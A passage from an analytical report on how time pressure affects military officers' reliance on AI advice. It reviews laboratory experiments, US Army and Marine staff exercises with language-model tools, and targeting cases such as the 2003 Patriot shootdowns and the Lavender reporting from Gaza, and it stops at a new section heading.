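People given 12 seconds used the advice less accurately and found the work more demanding. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) summarise the same experiment in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, saying that people detected fewer of the software's errors when they had less time. This is fairly direct evidence that time pressure makes people miss more machine errors on a military kind of task.

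In a 2007 experiment by Burke and others, time pressure made participants worse at telling friend from foe. This result is weaker evidence that haste makes people more willing to follow a machine, because haste also harms decisions that people make without one.

Tatasciore and Loft also varied the display's transparency, meaning how much it revealed about the reasons for the advice. Greater transparency made people's use of the advice more accurate, but it did not reduce the loss of accuracy caused by the shorter deadline. To illustrate with invented figures, if people made 70 percent of decisions correctly with the plain display and 80 percent with the fuller one at 25 seconds, those figures might fall to 60 and 70 percent at 12 seconds. A commander who sees that explanations help should not conclude that they also reduce the effect of a shorter deadline.

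A second drone experiment seems to show the opposite, that time pressure improves accuracy. In *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure on Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, Liu, Ghatas and colleagues (2017) tested 24 students at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, not drone operators. A simulated aircraft sent back ten images as it flew its route, and software drew a red box around anything it classified as a target. Participants had either five or ten seconds to correct any wrong boxes and then accept or reject the result. At the same time, they had to deal with intruding aircraft, proposed route changes and warning lights.

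| Software's reliability | Accuracy with 5 seconds | Accuracy with 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 84.9% | 86.0% |
| 80% | 85.5% | 77.8% |

Averaged over both levels of reliability, accuracy was about three points higher with the shorter limit, a statistically significant difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants' attention wandered when they had ten seconds. That may be right, but the average response took only 2.4 to 2.8 seconds in every condition, about half of the five-second limit, so the shorter limit can't have put much pressure on most decisions. Nearly all of the difference in accuracy also comes from one condition, the more reliable software with the ten-second limit.

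The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. If the software boxed the right targets 40 percent of the time and 85 percent of the final answers were right, participants must have corrected most of its mistakes. But Liu and colleagues attribute the quick responses in that condition to participants making few clicks to correct the software. These can hardly both be true unless the two percentages count different things. The experiment is therefore poor evidence either that time pressure helps or that it leaves reliance unchanged.

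One detail of its design does matter for a headquarters, which is that the system accepted the software's boxes as they stood if a participant ran out of time. The software's answer could therefore become final even if the participant did not trust it or had not looked at the image. In the experiment by Salatino and colleagues, a participant who ran out of time made no decision, and the next trial began. When people are too slow, a shorter deadline produces more machine decisions under the first rule and fewer decisions under the second. Researchers who count only final answers would see increased reliance in the first case but not the second, though the people might be behaving identically.

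### Belgian cadets and officers under a four-second limit

Salatino and colleagues studied 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, with an average age of 26. Each played a drone operator who had to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. The scenarios differed in the danger to civilians, allied troops and infrastructure. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong or pointless in others. The rest were moral dilemmas, where attacking could harm civilians and holding fire could lead to allied deaths.

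Participants had 15 seconds for half of the decisions and four seconds for the other half. They made some decisions alone and some with an AI recommendation, which appeared after they had read the scenario but before they chose. They then saw an image of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI. Participants attacked in 96 percent of the clear attack cases, 2 percent of the clear no-attack cases and 60 percent of the dilemmas. The researchers reported only one influence on these rates, the type of scenario, and did not list the AI or time pressure among the effects.

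This does not settle whether haste changed reliance, because the attack rate is a poor measure of reliance. If the AI recommends attacking in half of the dilemmas, an officer who always follows its advice will attack in half of them, but an officer who ignores the advice may do the same. Telling the two apart requires comparing each decision with the advice the officer saw.

The statistical tests also imply that the analysis of responsibility included only 34 of the 36 participants, and the analysis of decisions only about 28. The paper does not explain why the others are missing. If they were the ones who often ran out of time, the analysis left out the people whom time pressure affected most.

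Participants felt less responsible when the AI advised them than when they decided alone (average ratings of 69.1 and 75.2). They also felt slightly less responsible with four seconds to decide than with 15 (70.8 and 73.3). In the dilemmas, the difference between the two time limits was a little larger (70.3 and 73.8). These differences are small on a 200-point scale, and even with an AI and four seconds, participants placed themselves well towards the "fully responsible" end.

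Salatino and colleagues go further than their data when they take the effect of haste as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to over-reliance. Feeling responsible is an attitude, like trust, and the experiment did not show that people who felt less responsible checked less or followed more bad advice. A person given four seconds may also be right to feel less responsible than one given 15, since whoever set the limit shares the blame for the result.

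In *Split-Second Decisions* (2025), a later Belgian preprint, cadets and officers again played drone operators, with and without AI support and under high or low time pressure, but now some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. The AI made participants more likely to choose the wrong and morally questionable actions it recommended. Time pressure did not increase this effect, and on its own it did not significantly change participants' moral decisions.

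This comparison can separate the two effects of time pressure, and the preprint found no significant effect of either kind. Automation bias appeared in a military sample, but time pressure did not cause it.

The experiment tested obvious errors, which limits how far its findings apply to headquarters, where plausible errors are probably the greater danger. An officer can often see in four seconds that a machine is recommending an attack where there are no enemies, but the wrong travel time in the brigade's march table looks reasonable and takes minutes to find. Time pressure could therefore leave people able to reject absurd advice but without the time they need to catch a plausible mistake.

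The two Belgian papers should probably count as one body of evidence. The supplement to *Split-Second Decisions* describes 15 clear attack scenarios, 15 clear no-attack scenarios and 15 moral ones, the same sets that Salatino and colleagues used. The participants may also overlap, in which case the second paper is not an independent replication of the first. The two papers agree only partly on responsibility. The conference paper reports a general fall in participants' sense of responsibility under time pressure. The preprint links the fall mainly to working with the AI, especially under time pressure, and adds that participants seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made a mistake.

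According to the supplement, the team chose its dilemmas by having five officers rate 128 situations, of which they found 55 morally demanding. A second group of five then said in which of the 55 they would attack, and the team kept 15 in which at least one of them would. These experts chose to attack 20 percent of the time. If the dilemmas in the conference paper were the same ones, its participants attacked about three times as often as the experts. That difference is far larger than any effect of time pressure reported in either paper, though the experts were judging scenarios for a pre-test rather than playing drone operators.

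### How willing soldiers are to follow a machine

Time pressure can only make soldiers less cautious about AI advice if they are cautious to begin with. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) argues that legal scholars have too readily assumed that officers will defer to targeting software. He tested this assumption with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, they reconstructed a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

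Participants were more willing to approve a strike when human intelligence officers supplied the information than when the software did, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants got more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no sign of automation bias.

With more than 2,000 participants, this is by far the largest experiment on the subject with a military sample, and it gives reason to doubt that officers simply approve whatever the software recommends. But preferring a human source is algorithm aversion, in the strict sense, only if the software's advice is better than the judgement that replaces it. A lower approval rate also does not show how many of the approved strikes were based on wrong information, since people who distrust a machine on average can still miss its plausible errors.

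Shereshevsky reports comparisons between sources and between amounts of detail, but not between deadlines. Under a deadline, officers might skip the extra detail because it takes time to read, and go back to preferring the human source. Or haste might reduce their suspicion of the AI, as it did in van Rossum's experiment with a weak AI adviser.

Soldiers may also pay little attention to AI when they can see the answer for themselves. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, published by the Australian Army's research centre, reports simulations from 2024 in which participants decided whether to shoot, with or without software that interprets images. The software did not significantly influence their choices in simple situations where they felt confident about what they saw. Staff officers are rarely in that position, because they work far from the road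 or the target and get much of their information about it through software.

American cadets also did a timed task with AI advice in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), but the researchers did not vary the time limit separately from how much of each image they hid.

In the Air Force thesis *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002), participants ran a simulated command-and-control task while the experimenter varied their workload and how trustworthy the system was. People who trusted the automation more used it more, as in earlier research, but a heavy workload seemed to weaken the link. This suggests that how much people use a machine is a poorer measure of their trust in it when they are busy.

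The link between trust and use could weaken in two ways. People who distrust the software may use it anyway because they have no time for anything else, or people who trust it may be too busy to open it. Some of the MIT missile planners described the second problem and wished afterwards that they had used the software. In either case, a survey of how much officers trust their software would be a poor predictor of how they use it under pressure. A heavy workload is not quite the same as a short deadline, although an officer with too much to do usually faces both.

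### From seconds to hours

Most of these decisions took one person less than half a minute, while a brigade staff spends hours on an order and several people read it. Time pressure depends on how much time people have relative to the work, so this difference in scale matters less than it first appears. An officer with 90 seconds for a three-minute check is closer to Tatasciore and Loft's participants, whose time the researchers halved, than to Liu's students, who had time to spare.

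The kind of check used in the experiment is harder to generalise to a headquarters. The Belgian participants had the whole scenario in front of them, so with less time they could still look at it, only more hastily. Staff officers often have to leave the screen to check something, for example to telephone the weather section. If the call takes four minutes and they have three, they get no answer. Accuracy in a headquarters could therefore change little as the deadline shortens, then drop suddenly once there is no time for the most useful check. An experiment that compares only two time limits, both with all the evidence on the screen, would not reveal this.

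Staffs also have more than one person reading AI outputs. Suppose each of two officers misses 40 percent of the wrong outputs with enough time and 50 percent when hurried. If their mistakes are independent, 16 percent of the wrong outputs get past both officers with enough time and 25 percent when they are hurried. The second officer catches many errors at either speed, but haste still increases the number that get past both by more than half. If the second officer signs only because the first one has, the pair misses 40 and 50 percent, the same as one officer alone.

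Which case is more realistic depends on factors these experiments left out. Two officers who read the same convincing paragraph from a language model may well miss the same error, and each may feel less responsible because the other is there. The Belgian participants felt a little less responsible when a machine advised them, but they had no colleague to share the decision with. However, a real staff has specialists, and a logistics officer who has driven the route may see at once that two hours is too short, which a student in a laboratory would have no reason to suspect.

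Experience could also lead people to check less. Years of computer-aided planning had taught the Air Force officer at MIT to be comfortable with a plan that was good enough. Boussemart and colleagues warn that trained Navy strike planners might behave differently from their student participants, but do not predict in which direction.

None of these experiments combined staff officers, advice from a language model and a deadline that the researchers varied. A future experiment could do so by giving battalion staffs a language model's draft order with planted errors, some absurd and some as plausible as the wrong travel time. Half of the staffs would have two hours and half 30 minutes, and some in each group would write the order without AI. The researchers would record which source documents each officer opened and which errors remained in the final order. They could then see whether hurried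 staffs had stopped checking the draft or had checked it and missed the errors.

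## What staff exercises have shown

No public exercise has followed that design, but American staffs and staff students have planned with language models several times since 2024, and some have described what went wrong. Their planning took hours or days, and several officers read the same output, as they would in a headquarters.

### A plan that ignored its limits

On 18 July 2025, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a wargame at the US Army War College in Pennsylvania. A theatre army runs US Army operations across a whole region, in this game the Pacific. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report the college researchers' observations.

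The organisers at first discouraged the team from using Donovan because of lessons from an earlier game. When they allowed it, still in an early phase, the team immediately asked it for a solution. Donovan's plan ignored the limits on the team's resources, but it looked valid and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into play, the players realised they lacked the resources to carry it out. One of them still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the episode delayed the changes the team needed and nearly made it lose the game.

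The team probably could have compared the plan with its resources at the start, since the players found the fault themselves half an hour later, though the account doesn't list what they knew at the beginning. If the team could have made that comparison, it over-relied on Donovan. The team member's remark is a clearer sign of automation bias, because by then the team had evidence against the plan. But it was one person's remark, and the account leaves out how the others replied.

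The college already knew Donovan was weak at this kind of work. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, describe a week-long classified game in May 2025 in which Donovan guessed movement times from its data instead of calculating them. It also reasoned poorly about maps and lost track of earlier rounds unless its users managed its memory. The programme that paid for the licences could not pay for improvements, so these faults remained.

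In another exercise, on 1 July, Army officers training as strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first one, so an early suggestion from a machine does not always determine a group's conclusion. The students never considered Taiwan, and Donovan's responses never mentioned it, which the lead facilitator noticed. Wilcox and Metcalf blame the model's dependence on patterns in past data, but the students missed Taiwan too, and neither the scenario nor their papers mentioned it. The case mainly shows that a group and its software can overlook the same issue, and that only an outsider may notice.

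### Three orders at Fort Polk

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division fared better at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where visiting units fight a resident opposing force. Three captains on its staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the exercise for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In April 2026, their commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told reporters about what appears to be the same exercise (Breaking Defense, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, 2026).

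The brigade wrote three complete orders in about 23 hours each. Because it kept to the one-third/two-thirds rule, it must have had at least 69 hours between receiving each mission and starting it. It still had a deadline, but a much looser one than a brigade that must start within a day.

AI tools helped at several points. One listed the tasks, constraints and deadlines in the division's order, which let the brigade quickly send its battalions a warning order, an early notice that lets them start preparing. The captains say the brigade sent it within an hour of receiving the division's order, and Bell says it took under half an hour. Neither account gives how long anyone spent checking the warning order before it went out.

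In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation at a map for 20 minutes. The intelligence and fire support officers added details, and software transcribed the discussion. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's format. If the cycle took 23 hours, about ten hours remained for checking and refining the draft. In an eight-hour cycle with the same proportions, the staff would have had about three and a half hours.

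During the planning cycle, the captains saw four kinds of error in what the tools produced:

- wrong unit designations;
- inverted phase lines (lines on the map that commanders use to control when units advance);
- invented names for control measures, the lines and points that direct units on the ground;
- travel times that were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes.

The largest travel-time error matched the one in the invented march table. The captains write that the section chiefs caught the errors because the chiefs refused to treat the software's output as validated. The captains credit training and discipline, "not luck".

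The brigade probably also benefited from working out the operation by hand before using the software, because its officers then knew what the draft should contain. An intelligence officer who has just described the enemy's route can quickly see when the draft puts it in the wrong place. The War College team had no plan of its own to compare with Donovan's.

According to both accounts, the brigade did not use AI to devise courses of action, but the captains and Bell give different reasons. The captains say that this step depends on tactical imagination and the commander's sense of acceptable risk, and that a machine cannot take over command responsibility. Bell said that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". Better software could resolve Bell's objection, but it would not resolve the captains' objection about responsibility. Even so, in July 2026 the Army Research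 Laboratory took COA-GPT, its tool for this step, to a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, aiming to cut planning from days or hours to seconds.

The brigade used some of the time it saved for more checking. Bell said the staff spent longer on wargaming, the step that Pitts found tired staffs most likely to fake. The executive officer, who runs the staff, had an AI tool write awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early, and took them to a meeting. Bell also said that the battalions had their plans ready 72 hours ahead, which gave them time to rehearse and add obstacles, and that the defence then held. This is the best evidence from exercises that software can give a staff more time for judgement. However, no similar brigade fought the same battle without AI, so good preparation by the staff could also explain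 the result.

Neither account describes similar checking of the brigade's intelligence. Drones and other sources sent the intelligence section more than 25,000 reports in ten days, and Bell said that AI processed all of them. One officer reading them around the clock would have had about 35 seconds for each. Software had to sort them, and the section could at most have checked a sample closely. Each part of an order has a section chief who can check it, but a report that the software wrongly ranks as unimportant may never reach anyone who could catch the mistake.

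### Ninety seconds for a page and a half

The Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, which trains mid-career officers, has published the most about planning with AI. On 12 November 2025, 32 of its students wargamed a Pacific campaign using a language model that worked out the result of each turn. The model ran on Vantage, an Army data platform built by Palantir. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by two instructors and four students, gives a figure for how long officers reviewed the output, which the other reports do not.

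Each turn produced 800 to 1,200 words, including tables of losses, fuel stocks and new intelligence. The officers then met for a "rapid validation" of 60 to 90 seconds. At 240 words a minute, a common reading speed for adults, reading the text once would take about three to five minutes.

The formula for time per check gives a similar result. Each turn contained 100 to 200 data points. If all 16 officers in a group took part in the review, they had 5 to 14 seconds of one officer's time per data point. Checking a data point against a table takes longer, though the officers would not have needed to check every one.

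These numbers probably understate the time officers spent reviewing the output. A whole turn lasted 15 to 25 minutes, and officers may have read the results on their own screens before they met. In the Army's official account, *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, Hauck (2026) says that students analysed each output, which was about a page and a half long, and fed clarifications back into the software. Neither account separates reading time from the time spent preparing the next move.

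The officers found that the software's loss estimates were too optimistic and that it underestimated how many missiles the enemy would fire at once, so they corrected its figures using tables of hit probabilities. They also stopped it from moving supply units without orders. Several of the faults favoured the officers' own side, so a reviewer who had seen one would have known where to look for others. This makes a short review more useful than its length suggests. In the sixth turn, the software identified a fuel shortage that the supply planners had missed.

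The two groups using AI completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups without it managed one or two. The instructors and students count the nine turns as 900 because the software ran many random variations within each one. These variations show how far luck could change the result of a decision, but the staff still made and reviewed only nine turns' worth of decisions. There is no count of the errors that remained, so the comparison measures speed but provides little evidence about the quality of the checking.

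In another wargame at the college, the staff did stop to question a result. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes a turn in which three friendly companies had to pin down more than five defending enemy companies. The AI's result left the friendly force at 75 percent strength and the enemy at 40 percent. The staff thought this was too good to be true. When they asked for the reasoning, the AI answered that it had counted the full effect of artillery, attack helicopters and aircraft, which the staff had assumed would achieve little.

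The staff reran the turn with weaker support. Friendly strength fell to 65 percent with weak artillery, 70 percent with weak air support and 55 percent with both weak. The article concludes that these results proved the AI's logic sound.

The staff had time to check the AI's results, but they chose a weak check. The new runs showed only that the results changed in a sensible direction when the inputs changed. If the AI overestimates the effect of artillery by half, it will do so in every run, and the results will still look consistent. For an independent check, the staff could have worked out the losses by hand from the Army's tables or asked an artillery officer. They may well have been right to change their minds, since they had overlooked their own fire support. But they were persuaded by a good explanation from the system they doubted, followed by more output from what seems to have been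 the same system.

In another of the college's experiments, described in Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), 14 students analysed a mission by hand while two others did it with AI agents. According to the article, the pair took two hours and the larger group about five, although the article's breakdown of the larger group's time adds up to five and a half. The pair therefore used four staff-hours, compared with at least 70 for the larger group. The pair's briefing was an estimated 60 percent equivalent to the larger group's, or 90 percent without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams.

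The AI briefing lacked risk assessments because the students' instructions to the software had gaps. In this exercise the other group's briefing was available for comparison, but a headquarters that had cut its staff from 14 people to two would not have had a second briefing. The agent that wrote the slides received only the other agents' summaries, not the original order, so a reviewer would have had to go back through each stage to trace a claim.

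Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) reports on a two-week exercise in which 61 students played a division staff and AI played much of the corps headquarters above them. The corps's intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages with AI, while in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three. At two minutes a page, reading one would take 40 minutes instead of six. The cell running the corps had only one member, a medical service officer with limited experience of targeting and intelligence collection, who would have struggled to spot subtle errors in those fields. The article warns about errors in such products but doesn't list any that were caught.

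### Officers who turned to each other

At the Marine Corps's staff college, the difficulty was getting officers to use the software at all. A small number of students had access to a language model in four of the five planning exercises of the 2024–25 academic year. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), written by a faculty member and a graduate of the college, draws on surveys and the vendor's usage figures.

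Students used the model most at the start of planning, especially in mission analysis, and less as the process went on. They preferred to settle questions by talking to each other. They also used it more outside their own specialities. One Army artillery officer was much keener on it when he served as a logistics or information planner in the exercise than when he worked on artillery.

Officers consulted the model most on subjects outside their own specialties. This is a reasonable way to use a tool with broad but shallow coverage, but these were also the subjects on which officers were least able to catch its mistakes. An artilleryman who would immediately reject a wrong firing range might copy a wrong fuel figure. Chapa and Cantu do not say whether this happened, because the college did not record errors.

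Approaching deadlines could explain the fall in use later in the process, but so could the larger staffs in the final exercise, which meant that more students were working in their own fields and had less need of the model. Many students also had little experience of such tools and became frustrated when they could not get useful answers, which may have reduced use. The college did not vary the deadline to test whether time pressure was the cause.

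One group at the Command and General Staff College challenged its AI tool's assessments instead of ignoring them. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes an exercise in which students used 40 pieces of incoming information to work out which of five plans the enemy was following. The group had no intelligence officer, so it set up Anthropic's Claude to assess each report and keep a running tally. The students noticed that Claude gave too little weight to bridging equipment on one route, a sign that the enemy might be preparing a serious attack there.

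The students left Claude's assessment as it was and kept it as a second opinion to argue with. At the end, it put the chance of an attack along the other main route at 60 to 65 percent. Noll and McConnell do not say what the enemy was really doing or how long the students had, so readers cannot tell whether the students' correction was an improvement.

### Reports from Europe

Accounts from headquarters in Europe describe the push for speed but give almost no detail about checking. *Modernizing Military Decision-Making* (Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse, 2025) describes a programme, not a particular exercise, at US European Command, the headquarters for American forces in Europe, where all three writers worked. The command has brought more than 150 live data sources into Maven. Staff officers used to track the conditions for each major decision by hand in PowerPoint, and software now updates them.

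AI would next generate and compare courses of action. After a commander approved one, AI could also send out follow-on orders and adjust the supply plan. Quinn and colleagues want everyone in the command to understand the situation "without a briefing". Live data should remove many errors caused by outdated slides, but a briefing also lets a commander ask why a number has changed. Their article has no data on how staff officers check the new displays.

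In 2025, another American headquarters, the Army's task force for southern Europe and Africa, used Maven at its base in Vicenza, Italy, to wargame responses to a crisis. Army Times (2025) notes that the Army gave no details of the exercise.

The British Army tried its Asgard system in 2026 on Exercise Arrcade Strike, in which a NATO corps headquarters worked from a disused platform under Charing Cross station in London. Soldier (2026), the Army's magazine, reports that the system can turn days of staff work into hours, such as by reducing 1,000 images of enemy targets to the 20 that matter. An analyst can study 20 images much more carefully than 1,000, but the article doesn't mention anyone checking a sample of the other 980. A technical adviser explained the need for speed by saying that if an enemy needs five minutes to find and kill, "we have to do it in four".

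NATO has its own version of Maven, which reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June (NATO, 2026). NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) describes using it to design and control exercises. Using Maven this way could make it easier to plant errors in a scenario and see who finds them. Neither announcement reports how staffs check the system's advice.

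### Was it the clock or the first suggestion?

A team may adopt an AI's bad plan because it lacks the time to check the plan, or because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An anchored team may have plenty of time but spend it improving the AI's plan without considering whether to start again.

More time would help the hurried team but might not help the team anchored on the machine's plan. That team would do better to draft its own plan before seeing the machine's. None of these exercises could separate the two causes. Doing so would require groups with short and long deadlines, some seeing the machine's plan first and others seeing it after making their own, as well as groups without AI.

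Anchoring explains the team's behaviour in the War College game better than time pressure does. Wilcox and Metcalf mention no deadline that stopped the team from checking the plan. The only countdown in their article is in a fictional opening scene, where an officer has 60 seconds to authorise fire. The team member who defended Donovan's plan did so after the players had found the fault, so a lack of time to find it could not have been the reason. Time pressure may still have made the team reluctant to start again, since making a new plan takes longer than patching an old one.

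The experience at Fort Polk is consistent with this. That brigade had a deadline and caught errors, while the War College team had no reported deadline and was slow to abandon a bad plan. Unlike the War College team, the brigade's officers had worked out a plan before the machine wrote anything, which fits the effect of answering first in Swaroop's puzzles. But the two exercises also differed in software, task and length, so comparing these two accounts provides only weak evidence.

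Haste could also increase reliance on AI through anchoring. In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, William Barry and Wilcox quote a division operations officer as saying that a staff short of people or experience often finds it easier "to edit than create". A staff with 23 hours can sketch its own plan and use the software to write it up. A staff with two hours may have to start from the software's draft, and is then subject to both haste and anchoring. If so, time pressure affects reliance mainly through whether the staff or the software produces the first draft, and this effect would not show up in an exercise that gave every team a machine draft at the start.

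### What nobody counted

The main weakness of these reports is that they list the errors that people caught and say very little about those they missed.

| Exercise | Time recorded | Errors caught | Errors missed | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps staff college, 2024–25 | None | None listed | Not counted | A faculty member and a graduate |
| Army War College, July 2025 | Fault found after 30 minutes of play | Lack of resources, late | The same fault at the start | Researchers at the college |
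| Staff college wargame, November 2025 | Reviews of 60 to 90 seconds | Optimistic losses, too little enemy missile fire | Not counted | Instructors and students, some of whom built the tool |
| Staff college mission analysis | About 5 hours by hand, 2 with AI | Missing risk assessments | Not counted | An instructor and a student |
| Staff college intelligence exercise | None | Too little weight on bridging equipment | Not counted | A student and a professor |
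| 101st Airborne brigade, 2026 | About 23 hours per order | Names, phase lines, control measures, travel times | Not counted | Three staff captains and the commander |

The captains' account doesn't show how well the section chiefs at Fort Polk checked the drafts, because it doesn't include how many errors they missed. Catching 20 errors would be excellent if the drafts contained 21, but poor if they contained 40.

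A staff can estimate how many errors it has missed if two people check the same draft separately. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, then the second checker has found two thirds of the first one's errors. The second checker's 10 errors are therefore probably about two thirds of the total, which would be 15. Together the checkers found 14, so about one remains. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, as a wrong but plausible travel time may be, and it fails if the checkers talk to each other. However, the method needs only a second reader and a list. None of the reports mentions trying it, and none gives a rejection rate (the share of the software's outputs that officers refused).

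Comparison groups are also rare. The wargame in November and the mission analysis had them, but compared only speed and the quality of the product. The best design on record is from an earlier test, in 2024, with supply officers at several American commands. One team drafted logistics plans with AI and another without it, and the assessors did not know which team had used it. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tested generative AI to draft supply plans* quotes the director saying AI had proved valuable for some uses, but gives no scores or error rates. The Air Force's DASH experiments did count valid plans.

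The number of articles also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Wilcox co-wrote all three of the War College articles discussed here, and Thad Weist, an instructor at the Command and General Staff College, is an author of three articles from that college. Many of the writers built the tools, taught the course or served in the unit. They know details that an outside observer would miss, and several are frank about failures. But their accounts could still leave out wrong orders, because a staff can't report an error it didn't notice and has little reason to publicize one it did.

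Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence "anecdotal and experiential". Scale AI, which makes Donovan and would gain from larger trials, complains that experiments in AI wargaming are "weakly instrumented" and yield "too little comparative evidence". The Army's Mission Command Training Program could supply more comparative evidence. It observed five large exercises for corps and divisions in the 2025 fiscal year, and *FY 25 Mission Command Training Program* (Mower, Sabella and colleagues, 2026) sets out the lessons by military function. Observers who already watch a staff for days could also record how long officers spend on each AI output and how many outputs they send back.

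None of these reports documents uncritical acceptance of AI output caused by time pressure, though several warn of it. Barry and Wilcox expect people to accept machine solutions "particularly under the duress of combat operations", and the article on AI as a higher headquarters warns that officers may accept its products uncritically when time is short. The article on mission analysis also warns of uncritical acceptance, but doesn't attribute it to time pressure. None of the three describes an officer accepting AI output uncritically in the exercise.

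The War College game comes closest, but it involved no formal approval and no reported deadline. The wargame reviews lasted only 60 to 90 seconds, but officers used them to correct results, so at least some were real checks. Rubber-stamping would also be easy to miss in an exercise, because a correct order looks the same afterwards whether the officer checked it or signed it unread.

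## High-tempo targeting operations and the time given to review

Most accusations of rubber-stamping concern real wars, where critics say people approved a machine's targets without enough time to judge them. Armies keep their targeting records secret, so much of the evidence comes from anonymous officers, leaks and unreleased investigations. Only the oldest of the four best-known cases has an official figure for how long people had to decide.

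### Patriot crews in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it, while in semi-automatic mode it identifies and ranks threats and a person orders the shot. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. An American pilot also attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

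The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March when the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. To the Patriot crew, it looked like a missile coming at them. They sent a signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. According to the summary of the British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

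Waiting would probably have revealed the error. But if the missile had been real, the crew could have been killed while waiting, so it is hard to call this over-reliance without hindsight.

The British inquiry blamed several factors. The software defined anti-radiation missiles too broadly, the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications needed for a wider picture of the airspace. The crew had trained on generic threats but not on recognising false alarms. In the United States, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that a series of human and machine failures had caused the incidents. Kahn and colleagues report that the board judged the Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software unsuitable for the mission.

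The board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have raised about eight false alarms, almost as many as the real attacks. A crew trained to expect missiles would have had little reason to suspect that nearly half of its alarms were caused by friendly aircraft.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. Training that rewarded quick reactions and trust in the system had made that confirmation almost reflexive.

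Haste can also lead a crew to disregard correct information from a machine. In 1988, while fighting Iranian boats, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner Local Call that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the target was a man, and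 described his own role as "a stamp of approval".

According to Abraham, the army began to rely on Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred cases by hand and found about 90 percent of them correct. If so, the army knew that roughly one person in ten on the lists was probably there by mistake. Checking the target's sex would catch a few of those mistakes, such as when a militant's phone had passed to his wife, but it would not catch a male relative or a policeman who had been wrongly listed.

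The officer also said that he approved dozens of targets a day. Sixty reviews of 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, so if he remembered both numbers correctly, the volume of targets alone does not explain such short reviews. He may have had other work, or his superiors may not have expected him to look any longer. If his superiors' expectations were the reason, a slower pace of operations would not have produced more careful reviews.

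In a statement that the *Guardian* published in full, the army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because the officers described what they had done rather than what the directives required. The army gave no figure for how long its analysts took to examine a target.

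Later disclosures have mostly concerned other parts of the process. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, and the army acknowledged that its rules had changed. Looser limits on civilian deaths could have increased the harm even if every review had been careful. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were wary of targeting software, but they judged hypothetical strikes, not the approvals of late 2023.

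The 20-second figure therefore comes from an anonymous officer's memory of his own work. It is credible, since several of his colleagues described similar habits, but nobody outside the army can tell how typical it was. Retellings have also shortened it. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, cites *+972* as reporting that approvals were cut to "a few seconds of rubber-stamping".

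### The pace of Operation Epic Fury

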